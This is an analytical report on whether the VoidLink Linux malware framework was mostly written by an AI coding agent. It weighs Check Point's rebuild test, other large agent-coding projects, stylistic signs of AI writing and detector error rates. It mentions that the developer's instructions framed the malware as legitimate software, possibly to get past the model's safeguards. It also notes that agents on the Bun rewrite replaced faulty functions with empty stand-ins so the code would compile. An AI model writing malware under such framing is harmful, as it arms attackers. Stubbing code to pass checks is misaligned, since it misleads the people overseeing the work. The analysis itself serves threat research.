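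Check Point used the same application as the developer, TRAE, but may not have used the same model. The Check Point researcher who found VoidLink said on the podcast Cybersecurity Today that the team did not know which model the developer had used. Claude was a less obvious candidate by then. According to KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic's Claude models* (2025), TRAE stopped offering Anthropic's models in early November 2025, about three weeks before the date on VoidLink's earliest plan. It kept models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Users could still connect other models themselves, so the developer could still have used Claude.

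### Why the resemblance is weak evidence

Check Point's explanation of the result weakens it as evidence that an AI agent wrote VoidLink. The researchers wrote that detailed documentation makes the outcome fairly reproducible because it leaves the model less room for interpretation. It would also leave a human programmer less room. For example, VoidLink's documents include message formats and a register of command codes, and anyone who followed the documents would produce the same ones.

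The rebuilt code would therefore probably resemble the original whether an AI or a group of people wrote the original from those documents. Like the match with the coding standards, the resemblance is only weak evidence that an AI wrote the original.

A comparison with human programmers would have made the test more informative. If several people had implemented the same sprint and their code had resembled VoidLink less than the model's did, that would have been evidence for an AI author. Check Point could also have given the model a looser description of the same functions. If the resemblance had then disappeared, the detail in the documents would probably have been the cause of the original resemblance.

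An easier check would have been to compare VoidLink with the rebuilt code on details that the specifications left open, such as the names of minor variables, the wording of comments and the mistakes. Matches in those details would be hard to attribute to the specifications. Mismatches would mean little, however, because models differ in style and the researchers did not know which one the developer had used.

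The test also can't show whether the documents were written before the code, because code built from a description of a finished program would resemble that program too. Check Point did not list exactly which documents it gave the model. If they included the leaked bug-fix summaries, a resemblance was more likely.

The experiment supports the view that an agent could have written VoidLink. It showed that, at least for the early sprints, a commercially available model was able and willing to write this kind of low-level software, even in a language as uncommon as Zig. If the model had produced nothing usable from the developer's own plans, that would have seriously weakened Check Point's account of how VoidLink came about.

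### The missing design stage

Check Point gave the model finished plans, so the test covered only the second half of the method Check Point attributed to the developer. The researchers could not have repeated the planning step faithfully without the developer's design file.

The developer's own knowledge may have mattered most in the design. The researcher who found VoidLink said on Cybersecurity Today that the developer no longer had to write the code by hand but still needed to know Linux, malware and system engineering to specify it. Even if a language model wrote the specifications, somebody had to decide which features to ask for.

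Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift, has made a similar point about ordinary software. In a review summarised by Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*, he argued that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and the long-term care of a program more important.

Check Point's model also had an easier task because it started from finished plans. The rootkit code that Elastic Security Labs examined had gone through repeated prompting and revision, whereas Check Point's model worked from specifications that the developer may already have corrected. Check Point did not time its test, but the result would probably have underestimated how long the original work took.

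### How fast agents have written other programs

The best-documented large project of this kind is a rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from Zig, the language of VoidLink's implant, into Rust. Sumner (2026) reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the translation took 11 days. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Sumner supervised them alone, reading their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. He estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the job by hand.

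That is about 48,700 lines a day, nearly four times VoidLink's average. But the agents were translating a working program file by file, so people had already made nearly all the design decisions. Bun also already had tests with more than a million individual checks, which the agents could run against the new version. VoidLink's developer apparently had only a small codebase to start from, and the agent probably wrote many of the tests.

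The agents also had a better model. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, about five months after VoidLink's first build. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.)

Other projects began without a complete program to translate, which makes them closer to VoidLink.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks. They had no internet access, but they had established test suites and could check their results against an existing compiler.

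Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried a much larger project in January 2026. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had written over a million lines of a web browser in close to a week. But the company's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) quoted him in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI began building an internal product and had the company's agent, Codex, write all the code. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code, according to *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven.

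| Project | Lines | Time | Lines a day | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoidLink, first build | 88,000 | About a week | 12,600 | Unknown |
| Bun, translated to Rust | 535,000 (original) | 11 days | 48,700 | About 64 at peak |
| C compiler | 100,000 | Two weeks | 7,100 | 16 |
| Cursor's browser | Over 1 million | Close to a week | Over 140,000 | Hundreds |
| OpenAI's internal product | About 1 million | Five months | 6,700 | Not stated |

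VoidLink's pace falls well within this range. However, the Bun project shows that writing lines of code may be only a small part of the work. At peak, its agents produced about 1,300 lines a minute, or roughly 20 per agent, counting those that only reviewed code. At that rate, a single agent would need about three days to write 88,000 lines.

None of Bun's new code worked at that stage. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished the translation in about two days. They then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, and after that the failing tests. At one point they were replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins to make code compile, until Sumner changed the instructions. An agent could therefore have easily written VoidLink's 88,000 lines within the week, but it would have had less time to spare for making them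 work.

The number of agents is a bigger uncertainty. VoidLink grew faster than the compiler, which 16 agents built, and Lin found that single agents were slow on complex projects. If VoidLink's developer used only one, the pace was unusually high. According to TRAE's changelog, SOLO mode can run several tasks in parallel. This would help explain the pace that week, but Check Point did not report whether the developer used the feature.

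One person could probably have afforded to build VoidLink with an AI agent. At Anthropic's public prices, the compiler cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. The Bun translation cost about $165,000 and added just over a million lines, or about 16 cents a line. At those rates, VoidLink's first build would have cost roughly $14,000 to $18,000. The true figure could be very different, since the developer's model is unknown and the agents on the other two projects did a great deal of checking.

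Better models arrived soon after VoidLink's first build, so the later projects may overstate what its developer could do. Carlini used Claude Opus 4.6 and found that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, could produce a working compiler but not one that compiled any large real program. OpenAI's product is the fairest comparison by date, because OpenAI was building it during the same week. Its agents had more people directing them and wrote about half as many lines a day as VoidLink's developer apparently did.

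That average covers five months, including maintenance for people who were already using the product. Lopopolo also reported that progress was slow at first because the team had not specified the agent's working environment well enough. VoidLink's developer had detailed plans almost from the start, which could explain some of the difference. VoidLink's first build also had a lower standard to meet. The compiler had to pass demanding tests and Bun had to keep working for its existing users, while Check Point said only that VoidLink was functional on 4 December.

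## Signs of AI writing in the malware's own code

Only Check Point has described the leaked instruction file, but any researcher with a sample can study the malware. Sysdig, Ontinue and Elastic Security Labs each examined part of VoidLink's code and found signs that a language model had helped to write it. Most of these features also appear in code written by humans, and the companies sometimes drew opposite conclusions from similar features. The code alone therefore justifies a moderate suspicion of AI assistance, but it is weak evidence of how much the AI wrote.

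### What each company examined

| Company | Date in 2026 | Material | Features read as AI writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 16 January | Compiled programs, one with rootkit source code inside it | Uniform debug messages, "John Doe" placeholders, "_v3" names, template-like responses |
| Ontinue | 9 February | One compiled implant | Phase labels with one number missing and one used twice, verbose logging, rows of equals signs |
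| Elastic Security Labs | March | A separate collection of rootkit source code, compiled modules and scripts | Fixes numbered by phase, tutorial-style comments, decorative headings, long series of versions |

Only Sysdig published before Check Point's conclusion about AI was public. Ontinue published 20 days after that conclusion, but its researcher, Downing, did not refer to it. Elastic's researchers did refer to it and presented their findings as support. Sysdig's reading deserves extra weight because it came first, and people who already believe that a model wrote a program tend to focus on the features that fit that belief.

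The material each company had also limited what it could see, since a compiler removes the programmer's comments. The malware analyst Lindsay Kaye told Zorz (2026), in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, that log messages survive compilation, and that in AI-written code they may all have a similar structure and unusually good spelling and grammar. Kaye was speaking mostly from experience with scripts, since in her current job she had not knowingly taken apart malware written fully by AI.

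VoidLink retained more evidence of how it was written than most compiled malware does. Many samples still had debugging information, and one variant that Sysdig examined also carried about 700 kilobytes of rootkit source code so that it could compile a rootkit on the infected machine. Sysdig could read the source code's comments, which compiling normally removes.

Elastic worked from a separate leak of rootkit source code, compiled modules and scripts. The scripts contain the same server address that Sysdig found in the malware's loader and Ontinue found in the implant. This address links the leak to VoidLink much more strongly than the reasons Elastic gave. Elastic and Sysdig also quote the same Chinese comment about how the rootkit hides network connections. Their material almost certainly comes from one project.

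For the same reason, the three analyses are not three separate discoveries of AI-written malware. The digital fingerprint of Ontinue's file matches the first implant that Check Point Research listed on 13 January, so Ontinue was re-examining a known sample.

### Logging and numbering

Programs often write debug messages to show their developer what the code is doing. Sysdig found that VoidLink's messages had the same format in every module, which it considered too systematic for a person. Downing found long, formal messages in the implant, with words such as "successfully" and "initialized", and rows of equals signs as dividers. Downing argued that professional malware developers keep their logging short or cryptic and remove debugging information before release.

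*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human code with the output of three language models. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive, and it more often contained leftover debugging statements.

But developers also leave logging on while they are testing, and Check Point Research thought that many of the VoidLink samples were unfinished builds. Downing called the implant a production binary, which would make the logging stranger, but didn't explain how to tell a production build from a test build. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, covers 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. The team found verbose debug logging in many of the samples that were only demonstrations, and wrote that no operational attacker would leave it enabled. Because Unit 42 chose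 the samples for their AI connection, its study can't separate the effect of AI on logging from the effect of unfinished code.

The uniform format could also come from VoidLink's written coding standards, whoever followed them.

Ontinue also found unusual numbering in the implant's log messages, which label the steps of its start-up sequence as phases. The numbers go up to 8, but there is no phase 7, and two different functions are called phase 5. Downing thought a model had written the pieces in response to separate prompts and had not kept the numbering consistent between them.

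A person could easily make the same mistake. If each of the other numbers occurs once, the sequence has eight labelled steps, the right number for phases 1 to 8. Someone who moved the seventh step earlier and mislabelled it would produce this pattern.

Elastic Security Labs also found phases, but these were in perfect order. The oldest rootkit begins with a list of changes in five phases: security and logic faults, stealth, compatibility, stability and defences. Tags throughout the code link each fix to its phase, so [1.1] is the first fix in phase 1. Elastic thought the list read like successive requests to a chatbot. It did not recover any real prompts, but wrote its own examples, such as "Now improve stealth", to illustrate this. A programmer working through a code review might number the fixes in the same way.

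The companies counted consistent formatting, orderly numbering and broken numbering as signs of AI writing. Since both order and disorder counted, it is unclear what code would have counted as evidence against AI authorship.

The three findings can be reconciled, because a language model tends to be very consistent within one piece of work but may be less consistent between pieces, especially if the earlier ones are no longer in its context. Sysdig found another inconsistency of this kind in VoidLink's rootkit, where the numbers for hiding a port and hiding a process are swapped between two of the three control channels. Sysdig inferred that the code for these two channels had developed separately, but did not list the swap as a sign of either AI or human work.

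If this explanation is right, the breaks should fall between parts of the code that a model wrote in separate sessions, and the formatting within each part should be uniform. A researcher could test this by comparing the two phase 5 functions or checking when each first appeared in successive samples. None of the companies reported doing either. Without such tests, separate human authors would explain the breaks about as well.

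Downing also took the broken numbering as a sign that the code had little human oversight. This seems to conflict with Check Point Research's account, in which the developer reviewed and refined the work under a disciplined method. Both could be true if the developer tested what the malware did but paid little attention to its log messages.

### Version names and placeholder data

Sysdig also pointed to names such as "docker_escape_v3" and "timestomp_v3", and wrote that "everything is _v3". In a project that people had built gradually, one might expect version numbers to differ between components.

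Not quite everything is "_v3", however. In the list of plugins that Check Point Research published on 13 January, 33 of the 35 names contain the suffix. The two exceptions are "simple_test", which does nothing, and "hello_plugin", which gathers a few basic facts about the machine. (The security company S2W also counted 35 plugins. It could have taken the figure from this list, so its count is poor evidence that it examined the components itself.)

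The list also contains a "hello_plugin_v3" that does almost the same thing as "hello_plugin", so the developer seems to have named plugins without the suffix at first. Sysdig also found the suffix on "BeaconAPI_v3", which is apparently the interface plugins use to communicate with the implant. If "_v3" means that a plugin works with the third version of that interface, every current plugin would need the suffix, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

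The name "John Doe" is another doubtful sign. Sysdig found it in the decoy responses that VoidLink uses to make its traffic look like that of an ordinary website. It called such placeholder data typical of a model's training examples. Language models often use the name, but they learned it from people. Kaye told Zorz that placeholder names in malware can come from example code on the internet, which an author may have copied by hand or obtained through a model. Decoy responses also need fake data, and "John Doe" is an obvious choice.

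Sysdig's last sign is that the responses filled in every possible field, as if from a template. A person writing a decoy by hand would probably stop once it looked convincing. But a person could also fill in every field by copying a complete example from a website's documentation, so this sign too is suggestive at best.

### The Chinese comments

The companies disagree most clearly about the comments in the rootkit code. Sysdig listed them as evidence of human expertise because they were technically precise, did not read like machine translation, and reflected knowledge of a change in Linux 5.7 that had broken a common rootkit technique.

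Elastic Security Labs found comments in the same family of code that it thought a model had written. One example is the comment "XOR decryption" above three lines that plainly do that (XOR is a simple way to scramble data). The researchers argued that an experienced kernel programmer would not bother to explain this, whereas models routinely add comments explaining every step.

Sysdig's argument is the weaker of the two. The fluent Chinese makes it unlikely that somebody wrote the comments in another language and ran them through a translator, but a language model can write technical Chinese directly, and TRAE generated VoidLink's instruction file in Chinese. The comments are good evidence that the developer worked in Chinese, but little evidence that the developer wrote them. Knowledge of the Linux 5.7 change is equally ambiguous, since a model could have learned about it from programmers'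 public discussions.

Elastic's argument also has gaps, because inexperienced programmers, tutorial writers and people following rules that require comments explain obvious steps too. Kaye also told Zorz that describing each function in a comment is good practice in ordinary software, but that a malware author would not do it. Heavily commented malware is therefore unusual, but it is unclear how unusual, because analysts seldom see malware's source code.

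Every source file in Elastic's collection also had section headings decorated with lines of box-drawing characters, which programmers rarely type by hand. Elastic considered these headings typical of language models and took their presence in files for different Linux versions as a sign that one model had written or heavily revised them all. The headings look more like a model's style than a kernel programmer's. Their presence in every file is weaker evidence, since a developer who starts each rootkit from a copy of the last one copies the headings too.

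The comments that look most like a model's work discuss different approaches to a problem. In one file, the author tried to hide a connection by returning an error, and the notes move from one attempt to "Approach 2" and then to another idea. Elastic compared these notes to a model's reasoning left in its output. Programmers also leave notes about failed attempts, but they seldom number the alternatives.

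### Evidence of human work

Sysdig and Elastic Security Labs both thought a person had contributed a great deal. Besides the comments, Sysdig cited deep knowledge of the Linux kernel, the deliberate choice of Zig, and practical features such as resumable downloads and several fallback methods. Sysdig thought these reflected experience with real intrusions or with simulated attacks for security testing.

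A model could have supplied most of this knowledge. Resumable downloads are common in legitimate software, and models often add fallbacks without being asked. The choice of Zig could have been the developer's preference or part of a plan that the AI wrote.

Elastic's evidence mostly concerns testing and use. The files Elastic collected included rootkits compiled for particular Linux kernels, control scripts with real server addresses, and a start-up script that made the rootkit part of a larger set of attack tools. A model that only answered questions could not have rented those servers or tried the rootkits on a real machine. An agent such as TRAE SOLO can run commands, so it could have done some of the compiling and testing, but somebody had to give it the machines and decide what to attack.

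One folder holds ten successive versions of the small program for hiding network connections, each slightly different from the last. Elastic called the folder perhaps the most vivid evidence that a model had written the code. The company also cited the versions as evidence of human involvement, because they showed real cycles of debugging and testing.

That is not a contradiction if the model wrote each version and a person tested it and reported what went wrong, which is how Elastic pictured the work. But the files don't show who did which part. A programmer working without AI who saved a numbered copy before each change would leave the same folder.

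The series also looks somewhat more like the output of a chatbot than of a coding agent working through a plan, since an agent normally edits a file in place. Part of the rootkit code may therefore not have been written the way Check Point described. Elastic gave no dates for the files, so it is unclear whether they are older than the plans.

Sysdig and Elastic also drew nearly opposite conclusions about the developer's skill, and the finished code is compatible with both. Sysdig thought a skilled person had supplied the security expertise and used AI to save time on routine code. Elastic thought AI would let someone who understood the concepts produce a kernel rootkit they could not have programmed from scratch.

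### How far such signs should move a belief

Sysdig estimated a 70–80% probability of AI assistance but did not explain how it reached that figure.

It is easiest to work with odds. A probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1, because AI assistance is three times as likely as its absence. The evidence changes the odds by simple multiplication:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

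The likelihood ratio, already applied to the coding standards, here compares how often a feature appears in code written with and without AI help. A feature found in 60% of AI-assisted programs and 20% of others has a ratio of 3. The ratio needed to reach a 75% probability of AI help depends on the probability the analyst assigned before considering the feature.

| Probability beforehand | Odds beforehand | Ratio needed to reach 75% |
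|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 12 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1 |

To reach 75% confidence that VoidLink was written with AI assistance, an analyst who began at even odds would need only modest evidence. One who began by thinking AI assistance unlikely would need signs that are 12 times as common in AI-assisted code as in other code. One who assumed that three in four malware developers use AI would already be at 75% before examining VoidLink.

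By January 2026, coding assistants were so common that it would have been reasonable to start with a 50% chance that VoidLink was written with some AI assistance. Sysdig's signs could plausibly provide the combined likelihood ratio of 2.3 to 4 needed to get from there to its estimate. The claim that AI wrote VoidLink almost entirely was initially much less likely, and the same signs could not have made it nearly as probable.

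Multiplying the ratios of several signs is valid only if the signs are independent. Suppose that each of Sysdig's four signs has a ratio of 2. If they are independent, their combined ratio is 16, which raises a probability of 20% to 80%. But if one set of coding rules produced the uniform messages, the matching names and the full templates, those signs amount to little more than one. A single ratio of 2 raises a probability of 20% to only 33%.

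All the ratios in this example are invented. Measuring the real ones would require counting how often each sign occurs in human-written malware and in AI-written malware. None of the three companies published such a count. Ontinue used pattern-matching scripts to find more of the features it was looking for, but did not report how often they occur in other programs.

### How well software can detect AI-written code

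Researchers have measured error rates for automatic detectors, though mostly on ordinary source code. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a detector around a likelihood ratio much like the one above. They trained one version of a small language model on AI-written files and another on human-written files. For each token, a word or fragment of code, the detector compares how probable the two versions consider it:

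score = log P(token | AI version) − log P(token | human version)

A file's overall score is the average over the file. The researchers tested the method on 11,773 files written or changed by a model and 2,541 written by people. They set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of the human-written files.

The next table shows how much the detector's performance depended on what it could read. The last column applies the odds formula to a flagged file, starting from a 20% probability of AI involvement.

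| What the detector could read | AI-involved files caught | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 47% | 92% |
| Everything except comments | 21% | 84% |
| Code tokens only | 6% | 62% |

A flag is fairly strong evidence of AI involvement, especially when the comments are available, but the lack of a flag is very weak evidence against it. With code tokens alone, the detector missed about 94% of the files in which AI was involved, so the lack of a flag would lower the probability of AI involvement only from 20% to about 19%.

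Compiled malware is probably harder still. Xu and colleagues worked with source code, which keeps the names and structure the programmer chose. A compiler removes the comments and may discard many of the names. *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (2024) had already identified comments as the feature that best distinguished models' code from people's. The signals that worked for single functions also had almost nothing in common with those for larger units of code.

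The detector scored about 89 out of 100 on files that a model had written from scratch, but only 50 on human code that a model had completed and 45 on human code in which a model had filled gaps. Labelling every file as human would have scored about 39 on each of the last two types. VoidLink's code might therefore be relatively easy to recognise if Check Point is right that the agent rewrote it from end to end, but detection would be harder if Sysdig is right that a person wrote the difficult parts.

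*Droid* (2025) similarly found that its detectors did worse on mixed files the more human code remained in them. They also tended to mistake machine-written code for human work when the model had deliberately imitated a human style. About a third of their errors in sorting human from machine code were cases where they labeled human code as machine-written.

Some detectors score far higher on familiar material. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a competition on recognising machine-generated code, describes a system that misclassified only 601 of 100,000 samples of Python, C++ and Java code, three of the most widely used languages.

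Detectors perform much worse when the language or type of program changes. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), which assembled about two million samples from 77 models, found that detectors performed "far below practical usability" under these conditions. Even this collection is a poor match for VoidLink. It covers nine languages, including C and Go but not Zig, and leaves out files with more than 300 lines or any non-English text. The three stand-alone rootkits that Elastic found all exceed 300 lines and have Chinese comments.

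In one realistic test, Xu and colleagues ran their detector on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, when AI coding was uncommon, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of them. But the rate was about ten times higher in the worst-affected programming language, and when the detector judged individual lines, it wrongly flagged about 17% of them. An analyst who picks out a few suspicious lines or comments from a large program could easily make the same kind of mistake.

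Layout is also a poor guide to whether AI wrote a piece of code. A simple detector that used only spaces and line breaks scored 0.60, on a scale where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect sorting scores 1. Sysdig and Elastic relied on richer features, but nobody has measured how reliably those features identify AI-written malware.

### Whether the AI's work was visible

Check Point Research wrote in the March digest that the AI involvement was "invisible" before the leak. Sysdig's estimate contradicts this, because Sysdig based it on the malware alone.

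Check Point also made the point more cautiously. A summary in the same digest states that AI-assisted development is "not always obvious from the final product", and Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's part in malware as "often invisible in the finished artifact". Both statements are compatible with Sysdig's finding and fit Check Point's own experience, because its first report listed the plugins with their "_v3" names and noted the leftover debugging information without suggesting that a model was involved.

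Sysdig saw enough signs in the malware to raise the possibility of AI assistance, but it did not see everything that the leak later revealed. Based on those signs, its estimate of the AI's share was much smaller than Check Point's.

In general, analysts who rely on stylistic signs probably underestimate how much of the code AI wrote. These signs are clearest in comments, messages and templates, where a model can be wordy. Dense kernel code has fewer of them, so an analyst may credit it to a human expert just because they are missing. That inference is unreliable, since the detector caught only 6% of AI-involved files from their code tokens.

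VoidLink was also easier to read than a finished product would have been, because it still contained debug messages and embedded source code that Sysdig could examine. A developer preparing the malware for sale or long-term use might have removed both. Check Point's warning would then apply more strongly, because analysts would have little except compiled code.

Sysdig was right about VoidLink, but that is a single case, and nobody has published how often its researchers would give a similar estimate for malware that people wrote without AI. If they would give one for most well-organised malware, their success with VoidLink is weak evidence that they can recognise AI-written code.

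## Earlier victims and the number of people involved

Check Point concluded from VoidLink's files and servers that one person had probably started the project in late November 2025. Cisco Talos, which studied a group's break-ins using the malware, knew of victims from September. If Talos is right, some version of VoidLink existed at least about two months before the earliest leaked plan. An AI agent could still have written nearly all the code that Check Point examined, but the developer would have started with much more than an idea.

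### The group that used VoidLink

Boyd and colleagues named the group UAT-9921. They had medium confidence that it had been active since at least 2019, though not necessarily with VoidLink. They were more confident that it got into servers either with login details it already had or through flaws in Apache Dubbo, a Java tool that connects the parts of large applications.

Once inside, the group installed VoidLink to hide its presence. It also ran VoidLink's command-and-control software on compromised machines and used them to scan for further targets inside and outside the network. Most of the known victims were technology companies, and some were in financial services. Cisco Talos reported "multiple" victims without giving a number. Because the group scanned whole blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses, its researchers doubted that the group was choosing targets individually.

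Talos saw no sign that the group used AI tools during the break-ins. As far as it could tell, AI had helped to make VoidLink, and people then operated it themselves.

Outsiders cannot easily check the September date because Talos did not describe the implants from that month or publish their digital fingerprints. Its phrase "VoidLink-related victims" could mean machines that had the implant, or machines that the researchers linked to VoidLink in some other way, such as through a shared server.

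### Whether the break-ins were authorised tests

Talos could not rule out that it had seen red-team exercises, in which security specialists attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. VoidLink logs every action and assigns each user the role of SuperAdmin, Operator or Viewer. Talos seldom sees such roles in similar frameworks, but considered them crucial for operations under legal and corporate oversight.

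The leaked instruction file can be read the same way. Check Point thought its section on legal limits might be an attempt to get past the model's safeguards, but a company that carries out authorised attacks would have a legitimate reason to include such a section. However, business software often has roles and activity records, so a model might have added them without being asked.

UAT-9921's activity fits an authorised test less well. Red teams also use software flaws and stolen passwords, so those methods are weak evidence either way. But a red team normally agrees with its client in advance on which machines it may attack, which is hard to square with indiscriminate scanning and victims in two industries. Talos did not estimate how likely the innocent explanation was. If it is correct, a security company with several employees is a more plausible source of VoidLink than a lone developer,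 but that would not affect whether an AI wrote the code.

### Check Point's statements about victims

On 13 January, Check Point Research wrote that it had observed no evidence of real-world infections. It wrote in its weekly bulletin of 19 January that it had no confirmed infections to report. Both statements were about what the company knew, but in the blog post that accompanied its conclusion about AI, Check Point stated outright that VoidLink "was not deployed against victims or used in active attacks".

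The company's evidence could not support such a broad statement. In *Discovering Void Link*, Love names Pedro Drimel and Sven Rath as the two Check Point researchers who discussed the case on the podcast Cybersecurity Today. Rath, who found the malware, explained on the podcast that developers often upload their own malware to VirusTotal to see how many scanners detect it. A victim could also have uploaded VoidLink, so the upload neither proves nor rules out an infection.

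When The Hacker News (2026) asked Check Point about Talos's findings, Drimel replied that the company had seen no evidence of VoidLink in use in September or of the group's activity since 2019, and that it "cannot independently verify activity outside of the datasets and sources available to us". Check Point thus returned to the narrower position, neither accepting nor disputing what Talos reported.

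Talos's sightings should count for more than Check Point's lack of them, because Check Point was watching the developer's server and a public collection of samples, and a victim might not show up in either.

Elastic Security Labs also believed that someone had used VoidLink on real targets, because a control script for the rootkit contained real server addresses. This evidence is weaker because the addresses appear in the script's usage examples and one of them belongs to VoidLink's own control server, so the developer may have been testing the rootkit on their own machines. The files are also undated, so they cannot confirm that anyone was using VoidLink in September.

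### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

To reconcile its finding with a late-November start, Talos suggested that the documents that Check Point presented came from the development of version 2.0, while the victims had version 1.0. The Hacker News wrote that work on the malware may have begun much earlier than Check Point thought.

Talos does not make clear whether all the activity up to January involved version 1.0 or only the earliest part did. If all of it did, no known victim had the version that Check Point attributes to an AI agent. The statement on Check Point's blog could then be true of that version, although the company could not have known that.

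The version numbers are confusing. Rath said on the podcast that the first sample contained the text "void link implant core version 3.0", and at the time Rath took this to mean the framework was already in its third iteration. Nearly all the plugin names also end in "_v3". But if the dates on the leaked files are right, the project was only about a week old when somebody uploaded that sample, and Talos would call it version 2.0.

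Developers often number the parts of a product separately, so version 2.0 of the framework could contain version 3.0 of the implant. A model could also have generated the number even if there was no earlier version. If the implant really was the third of its kind, VoidLink's history may be longer than Talos suggested. Talos did not explain how it distinguished versions 1.0 and 2.0, and Check Point's article does not mention either number in its text. The case for an earlier version therefore rests mainly on the September victims.

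It gets some support from the instruction file, which refers the model to an existing design file and existing code. Version 1.0 would be an obvious source for both. But Check Point Research described the starting code as minimal, and a tool in use against several organisations would presumably have had more code than that. The developer may have given the model only part of version 1.0, version 1.0 may have been quite small, or Check Point may have underestimated the starting code.

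### What the week measures if VoidLink already existed

If Talos is right, whoever produced version 2.0 probably already had a design and working code, and perhaps some experience of what failed on real machines. VoidLink would then not have gone from concept to working malware in that week. Rath's remark that somebody wrote "this whole thing" in six days would apply at most to the new version's code.

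The argument that an AI wrote that code is stronger, unless a very large part of the code came from version 1.0. If the agent rewrote all the starting code, as Check Point believed, the lines were new even where they implemented earlier ideas.

In December, Rath downloaded new builds from VoidLink's control server. Features were added from one day to the next, faster than Rath could analyse them, though some may have been carried over from version 1.0.

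Talos still thought a small team would find it hard to meet the reported timeline of "around two months" without AI, so the earlier version did not make it doubt that AI had been involved.

### How strong the case for one developer is

Check Point Research wrote that a single individual had "likely" directed the work, but published little direct evidence that only one person was involved. Rath was more confident on the podcast, "pretty much sure that it's one developer". Rath cited the speed of the malware's development and the AI-written plans, which had already led Check Point to reverse its first view. The developer had given those plans to an AI agent, which in Rath's words was "simulating these teams".

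That is a good reason to stop believing in the three teams, but it doesn't show that only one person was involved. A plan with imaginary teams would look the same whether one person or four had asked the model for it, so the plan should hardly affect anybody's estimate of the number.

Rath also said, "I think we know this was written on a MacBook". Check Point's first report fits this, since it lists a plugin that would not work on Linux because it was compiled for a Mac. One computer would suggest one developer, but Rath did not explain how the team knew or whether all the builds came from the same machine.

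Check Point probably had the material for a better test of whether VoidLink had a single developer. According to Rath, every build contained debugging information. Such information often records the path of the folder where the program was compiled, which may include a username. Finding the same username in every build would be fairly good evidence for a single developer, while finding several would be strong evidence against it. Check Point has not published what these records contained or said whether it examined them.

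Talos, however, wrote that VoidLink's development "seems to be split into teams", without saying why. Its researchers knew of Check Point's findings and mentioned the planning done with an AI tool, so they may have taken the idea of teams from the same AI-written plan. If so, their remark is not evidence of a group. It would matter much more if they had seen signs of separate teams in their own material. Elastic repeated Check Point's view that there was one developer but also wrote about "the developers", though the plural looks like habit rather than a finding.

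The claim that AI wrote the code does not depend on VoidLink having a single developer, because two or three people could not have typed it in a week either. The number of developers matters for a separate claim, that AI now lets one person do what used to take an organisation.

### The people who wrote it and the people who used it

One person could have developed VoidLink while a group used it. Talos did not know how separate VoidLink's development was from its use. It did know that UAT-9921's operators had source code for the kernel modules, as well as tools for controlling implants without going through the command-and-control server. Talos took this as a sign that they had inside knowledge of how the implants communicate.

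The operators may have been close to the developer, but they could have obtained all of this as customers. For example, Sysdig found rootkit source code in one variant, so anyone with that variant had some of the source. The control script in Elastic's collection sends commands directly to the rootkit, and a developer could easily supply a tool like that along with the malware. Source code for the implant or the dashboard would point more clearly to the developer, but Talos did not report that the operators had either.

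VoidLink's design allows for several users. Besides the three roles, Elastic found that one version of the control script could search for a rootkit whose access settings had changed, and thought this was for cases where a previous operator had changed them. These features show that the developer or the model planned for more than one operator, but not that there ever was more than one. Check Point had access to the dashboard for a time and might have been able to see how many user accounts it had, but published no figure.

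One person could therefore have both built and used VoidLink. A member of UAT-9921 could also have built it for the others, or an outsider could have supplied it. Talos did not estimate the size of UAT-9921, so it might be one person.

### How the developer and the agent divided the work

Check Point Research compared the developer to a product owner, the person on a software team who decides what the others should build and whether the result is good enough. By its account, the work was divided roughly as follows:

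| Work | Developer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Supplied a design file and some code | None |
| Planning | Set the goals and asked for a plan | Wrote the architecture, schedules and coding standards |
| Programming | Little or none | Almost all |
| Testing | Tested by hand | Wrote and ran tests for each feature |
| Integration | Made the parts work together | Not specified |
| Between sprints | Refined the specifications and planned the next sprint | Revised the code to match |

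Some of this is based on how the method usually works, not on observation of the developer. Check Point listed the human tasks when describing its own attempt to rebuild VoidLink, and it did not have the developer's conversation with the agent. The developer may have corrected code by hand every day or approved whatever the agent produced.

Opinions differ on how much skill the developer needed. Check Point Research credited the developer with "deep security knowledge" in its March digest, and Drimel said on the podcast that a very junior programmer could not have produced such code. But Rath also thought that VoidLink contained no new technique and stood out for its engineering and its many features. If so, the developer could have taken much of the design from existing attack frameworks, or from a model that had learned about them. Check Point noted in its first report that the plugin system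 resembled that of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks.

VoidLink's mistakes suggest that nobody checked the agent's work very closely. Every build contained debugging information, and Rath mentioned that the control server identified itself as VoidLink's to anyone who connected. Rath blamed the agent, whose instructions described the project as legitimate software and so gave it no reason to hide anything. Even so, a developer experienced in covert work would probably have noticed both problems before using the malware on a victim.

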